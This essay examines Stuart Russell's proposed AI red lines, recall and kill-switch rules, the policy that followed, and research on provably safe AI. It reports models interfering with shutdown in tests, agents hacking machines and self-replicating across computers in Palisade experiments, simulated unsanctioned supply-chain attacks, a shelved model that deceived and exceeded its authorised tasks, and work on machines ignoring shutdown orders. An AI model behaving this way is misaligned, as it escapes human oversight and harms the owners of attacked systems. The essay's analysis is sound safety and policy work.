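In his written testimony of July 2023, Russell named four unacceptable behaviours: self-replication, breaking into other computer systems, giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real people. He said that a system that did any of these should be taken off the market immediately and its provider possibly fined. He also tentatively suggested a rule against revealing secrets in the training data. He acknowledged that a system that met all these requirements could still do harm.

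He also proposed a termination obligation, taken from guidelines the Center for AI and Digital Policy published in 2018. Providers would have to build in a "demonstrably effective" way to shut down a system, including any copies and active programs derived from it, and to trigger the shutdown under set conditions, such as self-replication. Recall alone would not be enough if a system had replicated itself, because a copy on someone else's computer would keep running after the company stopped selling the product.

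In the hearing, Russell divided the behaviours differently. Hacking and self-replication would trigger the "kill switch", while recall would apply to "anything from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons".

### How recall was meant to work

Russell also hoped that recall would change how companies spend money. He told the senators that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, a rate roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget. In his written testimony he gave a lower figure, $20 billion in the first three months of 2023. No government agency could match that, so he wanted the companies to pay for the missing safety research.

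According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Stuart Russell said that a company whose system broke a rule would have to keep it off the market until it could demonstrate that the system would never do so again. This could put the company out of business, so it would have a strong incentive to find out how its systems worked or, if it couldn't, to redesign them so that it could.

If a recall would cost a company $10 billion, research that cuts the chance of a recall by ten percentage points is worth $1 billion to that company. But hiding violations also cuts that chance, and is probably cheaper. Blumenthal asked whether AI companies should have to report failures, as airlines do, and Russell replied that reporting would have to come before recall.

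Recall also happens after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for defamation. But *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. The kill switch is meant for such cases, but some models have interfered with their shutdown mechanisms in laboratory tests.

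### Three objections

Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled a product. He thought recall would need "a cop on the AI beat". Russell had made a similar point earlier in the hearing, estimating that companies commit hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year by phoning people on the Do Not Call list. But recall should be easier to enforce for AI than for cars if the model runs on the company's own servers. Amodei pointed out that a company can alter such a model or cut off a user at any time.

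Developers might also object that LLMs have no notion of truth and are only trying to help, so nobody can promise that they will never break the rule. "This is no excuse," Russell told the senators. That standard is very demanding, because a service that gives a billion answers a day and defames someone in one of every ten million would violate it 100 times a day. Read literally, the rule would have removed ChatGPT from the market at once, since Russell's own testimony describes three people it had falsely accused. Such a strict rule is easier to defend for hacking or biological weapons than for defamation, which courts usually deal with through damages.

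Open-weight models raise the hardest objection, because a developer cannot recall the copies once it has published a model's parameters. In July, Russell wrote that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible". At the hearing, he suggested that publishers might be liable for misuse, like a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets.

In December 2023, Russell proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he said in the same statement that it is "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails from open models, and someone who can do that can probably delete the shutdown code as well. The proposal might work on careless users, but to stop determined ones, Russell proposed hardware that won't run software without a proof of safety.

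### From a list to "red lines"

In the December statement, Russell also began to call these behaviours "red lines". His list kept self-replication, hacking and defamation, and added disclosing classified information relevant to national security. It no longer included guidance on weapons, although the statement discussed AI help with pathogens as a risk. He offered the list only as examples, so the omission may not mean much.

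In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, took up the idea in Beijing. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter, reports that 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including Bengio, Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Russell also signed, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

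IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers self-replication, weapons and serious cyberattacks. It leaves out defamation and adds self-improvement, seeking undue power, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these. Its test for replication is also stricter. Russell's July rule applied to a system that "exhibits" a behaviour, whereas the Beijing statement says no system should "be able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance. A model could therefore violate the Beijing statement without making an unauthorised copy.

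Critics often say that red lines are too hard to define, and Russell has partly agreed. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), he and eight co-authors listed nine possible behavioural rules and said that a good rule should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. Two of Russell's original four behaviours, weapons advice and defamation, fall short of these criteria. He and his co-authors admitted that weapons advice is hard to define, because what counts as effective help depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries.

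The OECD essay suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then using case studies to narrow the grey area. It describes self-replication as a promising candidate because it involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is much harder to classify, since a system may need more computing power for a harmless task.

On 22 September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, urging governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reports initial support from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. Russell signed the call, and his Berkeley centre helped to organise it.

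The Global Call for AI Red Lines endorses no specific red lines, which probably made it easier to sign but left the difficult work of choosing them for later. Its examples include bans on systems that can replicate without authorisation and on systems that people cannot immediately shut down. The campaign reports six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. With less than a month to the deadline, it has not produced an agreement between governments.

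*Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI systems keep crossing proposed red lines, and that each time people argue about definitions and nothing else changes. Karl von Wendt, whose earlier discussion of red lines the essay cites, replied that murders do not make criminal law unnecessary. The essay's author answered that red lines are useful only if someone enforces them, and that each ignored line weakens the next. That answer is a good argument for Russell's version, which attached a penalty to each behaviour from the start.

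### Self-replication

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into smaller skills. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 86 RepliBench tasks in 20 families. The tasks include obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (its trained parameters), installing them on new computers and keeping the copy running. On 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But RepliBench tests these skills separately, and a model that can do each step may still fail to do them in sequence.

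*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested hacking and self-replication together. Palisade Research instructed AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on an isolated network and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

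The researchers' success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures gives a lower figure for some models:

| Model | Release | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
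| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

In another demonstration, a small Qwen model copied its own weights to a second computer. The new copy then attacked a third computer, which attacked a fourth. The computers were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

These were easy targets, each with a single simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had provided computers powerful enough to run the model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, examined RepliBench and one other 2025 study and found that their results conflicted. Neither had shown a model replicating over a long period while acquiring resources and avoiding detection. Air and colleagues did not show this either, but they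 showed rapid progress on a large part of the problem.

Claude Opus 4.6 arguably crosses the Beijing line, since it can make a working copy of a model without human assistance. Russell's July rule made no exception for copying at a person's request, and the World Economic Forum article says that behavioural red lines apply even when a user requests the action. The small Qwen model, which copied itself, therefore appears to have broken the rule, though only in a test.

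### Hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. That June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

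AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

Those results concern ability. Evidence about behaviour came in September 2026, when AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach their victims through software or services the victims rely on. The simulated attacks are close to what Russell meant by cyberinfiltration, except that they had no real victims.

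Russell did not say whether a system that breaks a rule in a test should be recalled. Without such recalls, regulators would have to wait for a real attack. But recalling systems over test results would give companies a reason to test less thoroughly, unless the law also required the tests.

### Help with biological weapons

Amodei's forecast of two to three years meant some time between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The best direct test comes from the start of that period. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not significant.

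So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. AISI has found larger effects on narrower tasks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only internet access. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, so the two results are compatible.

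Amodei's forecast therefore looks too early for the models of mid-2025, but the trial does not show whether it was right for the much more capable models of 2026. The trial also illustrates how hard Russell's rule would be to apply, because a model can give accurate guidance without measurably improving what a novice achieves.

### The radio host's lawsuit

Mark Walters, an American radio host, was one of the three people in Russell's testimony. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

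In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could be wrong and the journalist soon found that the answer was false. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and had suffered no actual damage.

Russell's rule would have led to the opposite result, since he did not make recall depend on fault, damage or whether anyone believed the statement. The court's approach seems more sensible for a single false answer that one sceptical person read. However, it encourages companies to add warnings, whereas Russell wanted them to fix the underlying problem.

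### What became law

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation in September 2023. It called for an independent body to license developers of advanced models, compulsory incident reporting, a right for people to sue over harm, and "safety brakes" on high-risk uses of AI. It did not include Russell's list of behaviours that would lead to recall. Congress has not enacted the framework.

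California came closer to requiring a kill switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to completely shut down all copies under their control. It did not address the problem of open-weight models, which Russell had tried to solve. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Russell had said recall would need such reporting, but SB 53 does not provide for recall.

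Other state laws mostly restrict how people may use AI. The OECD essay lists measures in Texas, New York and California against manipulation, unlawful deepfakes and violations of constitutional rights.

The European Union has the nearest equivalent to compulsory recall. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply. The Commission decides case by case, and no behaviour leads automatically to recall. The Act also requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, though the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone that rule.

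In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Russell had said that nobody could yet write this kind of definition. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. If that is right, the bill shows why Russell preferred to begin with specific behaviours. By November, Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

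In the United States, developers still largely decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model did not meet its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

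OpenAI acted before any customer had used the model, which is better than a recall. But it had set the standard and judged the result itself, and it could have released the model anyway. No US regulator had to agree that the problems were gone before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

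## Proof of safety, from the testimony to present research

In his written testimony of July 2023, Russell argued that developers should have to convince somebody else that a system is safe before they release it. He took this principle from nuclear power, aviation and medicines, where a provider must show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it. If a provider could not show this, he wrote, "so be it". He also cited sandwiches, because food safety experts had assured him that far more rules apply to them than to AI.

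A company can meet that demand without a mathematical proof, as drug makers do with clinical trials. But Russell also expected researchers to develop AI that is provably safe and beneficial, and said the law could make it compulsory once it existed. In his December 2023 statement, he moved the proof requirement earlier, writing that regulators could "at minimum" require proofs, before release, that a system would not show the behaviours on his list. Nobody could have proved this about any LLM in 2023, so this requirement would have kept all of them off the market if Congress had applied it immediately.

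Regulators would also have needed to know what to ask for, and according to Russell, nobody could yet define the systems that threaten human existence. They could not require a standard design, as they can with reactors, because no AI design offered reasonable assurance of safety. Developers instead relied on correcting a model's behaviour afterwards, through human feedback or Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. Russell extended the reactor comparison to these methods, writing that they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

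### Why passing tests was not enough

Russell's best evidence against relying on tests came from the board game Go. The strongest Go programs were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, so the human should win about one game in 300.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked one of these programs, KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. This attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat it.

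In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used 10 million steps of search for each move. One of the researchers also learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Russell told the Senate that an "average human player" could do this, which is an exaggeration, because Wang and colleagues call the researcher their "resident Go-expert".

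KataGo's developer then added examples of such positions to its training data, which made the attack less reliable but did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker, which builds a larger ring, still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps per move. The same researchers tried repeated rounds of attack and repair, then a different type of network, but new attackers beat both.

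Researchers found the flaw by testing, which is a good reason to pay people to attack a system before its release. But better testing is only part of the answer. KataGo had already played millions of games, and several repairs failed even though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. A system that passes today's tests may still have flaws that a determined opponent will find later.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Russell said that he tended towards approaches with mathematical guarantees, and gave nuclear power as an example of progress. He believed that designers originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to a million years and then to 10 million. This overstates how much the requirement has tightened, at least in the United States, where the regulator's usual benchmark for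 core damage is still about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The lower figures are closer to what designers calculate for newer reactors.

Establishing such figures by waiting for accidents would take too long. If the chance of an accident each year is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Showing with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in 10 million years would therefore take about 30 million accident-free years. Engineers instead calculate the figures from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies and the ways those failures could combine. They can do this because they understand the design, and Russell thought that kind of understanding was missing for LLMs.

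Such calculations can still go badly wrong. The world has had five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. At Fukushima, a tsunami higher than the designers had planned for knocked out the backup power of several reactors at once.

### A proof that travels with the program

Russell cited George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-carrying code* for a stronger kind of guarantee. In Necula's scheme, the owner of a computer publishes a safety rule, and whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The computer checks the proof before running the program.

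Suppose the owner allots a program 100 memory slots, numbered 0 to 99, and forbids it to write anywhere else. The program fills its slots with zeros:

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    slot[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The supplier's proof rests on one claim, that *i* is always a whole number from 0 to 100 when the program reaches the top of the loop. The computer has to confirm the following:

- At the start, *i* is 0, so the claim is true.
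- The program writes only when *i* is below 100. Given the claim, *i* is then between 0 and 99, so the write stays inside the allotted memory.
- After each write, *i* goes up by one. It was at most 99, so it is now at most 100, and the claim is still true.

These steps cover every pass through the loop, and checking them would take no longer if the loop ran a billion times. If someone changes the 100 in the program to 101, the second step fails, because the program could now write to slot 100. The computer then does not run the program.

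The supplier has the difficult job of finding the right claim. No general method can decide for every program whether it stays inside its memory, but checking a finished proof is routine. The owner does not have to trust the supplier, because if anyone tampers with the program or the proof, either the proof fails or the program still obeys the rule.

### Computers that run nothing by default

Ordinary computers run almost any program unless security software recognises it as malicious. Russell wanted to reverse this, so that a computer would run only programs known to be safe. At first, the hardware could check only for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many browsers already did. Later, each program would have to come with its own proof of safety, and governments would no longer need an authority to decide who may publish software.

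He proposed this mainly because of people who would ignore any law. They can copy software, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Russell accepted that the change would be a "huge lift" and suggested that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on the new machines. He still held this view in November 2026. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he proposed building a security lock that nobody could remove into chips during production.

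Chips that people already own would have no such lock. Applying proof-carrying code to AI also poses a technical problem. An LLM consists mostly of weights, and a fairly ordinary program reads them and does the arithmetic. One could prove that this program accesses only the memory assigned to it, but the proof would hold for any model it loaded, including one that gives accurate instructions for making nerve gas. A useful proof would have to cover the weights and what happens when people act on the model's text.

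That is far harder to specify than a memory limit. "The slot number is between 0 and 99" refers only to things inside the computer. Russell and his co-authors acknowledged in their World Economic Forum article that "The system does not help anyone build a weapon" depends on the user's knowledge and intentions, and a verifier has no access to either. The same paragraph may help a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist, and someone can split a forbidden question into twenty harmless ones. A developer could prove that a model never outputs certain phrases, but a user could ask for the same information in other words.

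Some of Russell's other rules are easier to approach because developers can prove properties of the hardware around the model. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a simple device limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights out through that connection would take 1,000 days, whatever the model did. Engineers could plausibly verify such a device. But it would not stop the model from installing a different, open-weight model elsewhere, as the Claude and GPT models did in Palisade Research's experiment.

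### Four lines of research

Russell's written testimony named four lines of research on AI that is safe by design:

- systems that learn what people prefer, including through human feedback
- "formal oracles", which can reason only in ways that logic or probability theory permits
- "well-founded AI", built from components whose meaning is clear enough for engineers to work out how the whole system behaves
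- formal methods, the established field of proving that programs are correct, which had little contact with AI research.

He wrote that formal oracles could not deceive or give incorrect answers. That claim is too strong, because valid reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion.

In September 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that a powerful AI could search for programs and proofs. Nobody would have to trust or even understand that AI, because a small, simple program could check its proofs. They also hoped to extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

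*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Russell, Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, sets out a more general framework. It requires a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, so a figure like those for nuclear reactors could qualify.

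Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. In a simple world model, each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 30 to 60 points, depending on the patient. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below 70. If the current level is *g*, the verifier can prove that any dose up to (*g* − 70)/60 units is safe, because even the most sensitive patient's blood sugar will then fall no lower than 70. At a level of 160, this allows 1.5 units. A controller that assumed the average effect of 45 points would give 2 units, which could lower a sensitive patient's blood sugar to a dangerous 40.

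The world model does not have to be exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. But if it leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the patient may collapse after a run even though the proof contains no mistake.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson made this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model and measurements behind it are accurate. The dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve cells, bodies and human behaviour, which nobody can simulate in nearly enough detail. Dickson doubted that AI would close this gap before it became dangerous itself. He also pointed out that a proof about a physical machine is less portable than a proof about a program, because a computer can check the exact code it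 is about to run, while somebody has to inspect a machine to find out whether it still matches its description.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had already answered part of this. A world model need not be complete, and the paper recommends overestimating possible harms where feasible. Engineers can also choose a question they can answer. Instead of simulating a pandemic, for example, they could try to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not start an order until a screening program has approved it. The screening program might still miss something dangerous, but the proof would rule out one way of bypassing it.

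This reply is convincing for insulin pumps and DNA machines, which do one job, but much less so for a general assistant, whose answers can affect almost anything. Under a cautious enough world model, nearly every chemistry lesson could help a poisoner, so only a system that refused to teach chemistry could be proved safe. Dickson's objection therefore weakens Russell's hope of proving AGI safe more than it weakens the case for using proofs in general.

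The largest public attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. David Dalrymple, who led the writing of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme, and Bengio joined as scientific director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check other AI systems' proposed actions. It intended to test the gatekeeper in areas such as electricity networks, where engineers already have good models.

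### What cheaper proofs would change

Formal verification used to be extremely expensive. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines for a program of about 8,700, and took around 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. In 2026, AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs that settled long-open mathematical problems, so they can probably do much of the work of verification at a small fraction of the cost. Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that AI would find the proofs now looks well founded.

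A mathematician who sets an AI to work on a famous problem starts with a precise statement that other experts have studied for years. No such statement exists for "this model will not defame anyone". An AI could draft one, but people would then have to judge whether it captures what they meant, and they could easily miss an omission. Even the careful specification of the seL4 kernel left things out. Its proofs do not cover how long operations take, and in 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that steal secrets from processors by measuring those times.

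If proofs become easier to produce, they could still make people much safer in the near term, even without a definition of safe AI. AI could verify the operating systems, network equipment and shutdown mechanisms that developers use to contain their models. It could also rewrite vulnerable software with a proof that certain types of flaw are absent, which would give a model fewer ways to hack in.

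### Russell's position in 2026

By 2026, Russell was talking less about proof and more about how much risk governments should accept. At a summit in India early that year, he recommended setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

The phrase in that headline comes from a conversation Russell has often described. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels quotes a podcast in which Russell said that the head of one AI company expected no effective regulation until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Gardels ends by treating this prediction as Russell's own, but in the quoted passage Russell was reporting the executive's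 view. Russell did say that most people he talked to thought AI would escape human control before anyone worked out how to control it.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He compared this to the safety car that slows Formula One drivers without ending the race. Russell rejected the comparison, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a *Guardian* article. A new aircraft may carry passengers only after it has passed its tests and received a government certificate, however long that takes. Russell likened Amodei's plan to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. He acknowledged that Amodei also wanted to require certificates for models above a certain level of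 ability, so the two disagreed less than the argument over safety cars suggests.

Russell also said the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million a year, whereas some company heads put the danger at one in ten or one in five. If losing control killed all eight billion people, his limit would mean an average of 80 deaths a year, which is stricter than societies accept from cars but not absurdly strict. Nobody knows how to calculate this risk for any existing model, so a regulator who applied his limit today would have to refuse every system that might plausibly become superintelligent. Russell's article suggests that he would accept this. He argued that people have the right to stop a technology that is unacceptably dangerous, even after investing trillions of dollars in it.

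In October, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell told *The Information* that perfect alignment with human goals was unattainable. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He said it had led people to think that they must build machines that know exactly what humans want, and that they could do this once and then leave the machines to run.

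Russell had not given up on provable safety. He had argued for years that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, because this makes it more likely to defer to them. He and three colleagues worked out a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the machine lets the owner decide, and the owner permits the action only when it is good, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A machine designed to benefit its owner will therefore leave the owner in control of the off switch. But if the machine is certain that the action is worth 10, letting the owner decide doesn't raise the average.

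The result depends on the owner judging well and on the machine starting with sensible beliefs. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that a machine with mistaken assumptions about human preferences may ignore an order to shut down. Developers would also have to decide whose preferences count. Russell said in his November interview, according to Daily Baltic, that a system that lacks information should put humanity's interests above the individual user's. That rule would be sensible for a request about pathogens, but it would be much harder to apply to a request for help in a strike or an election, where people disagree about humanity's interests.
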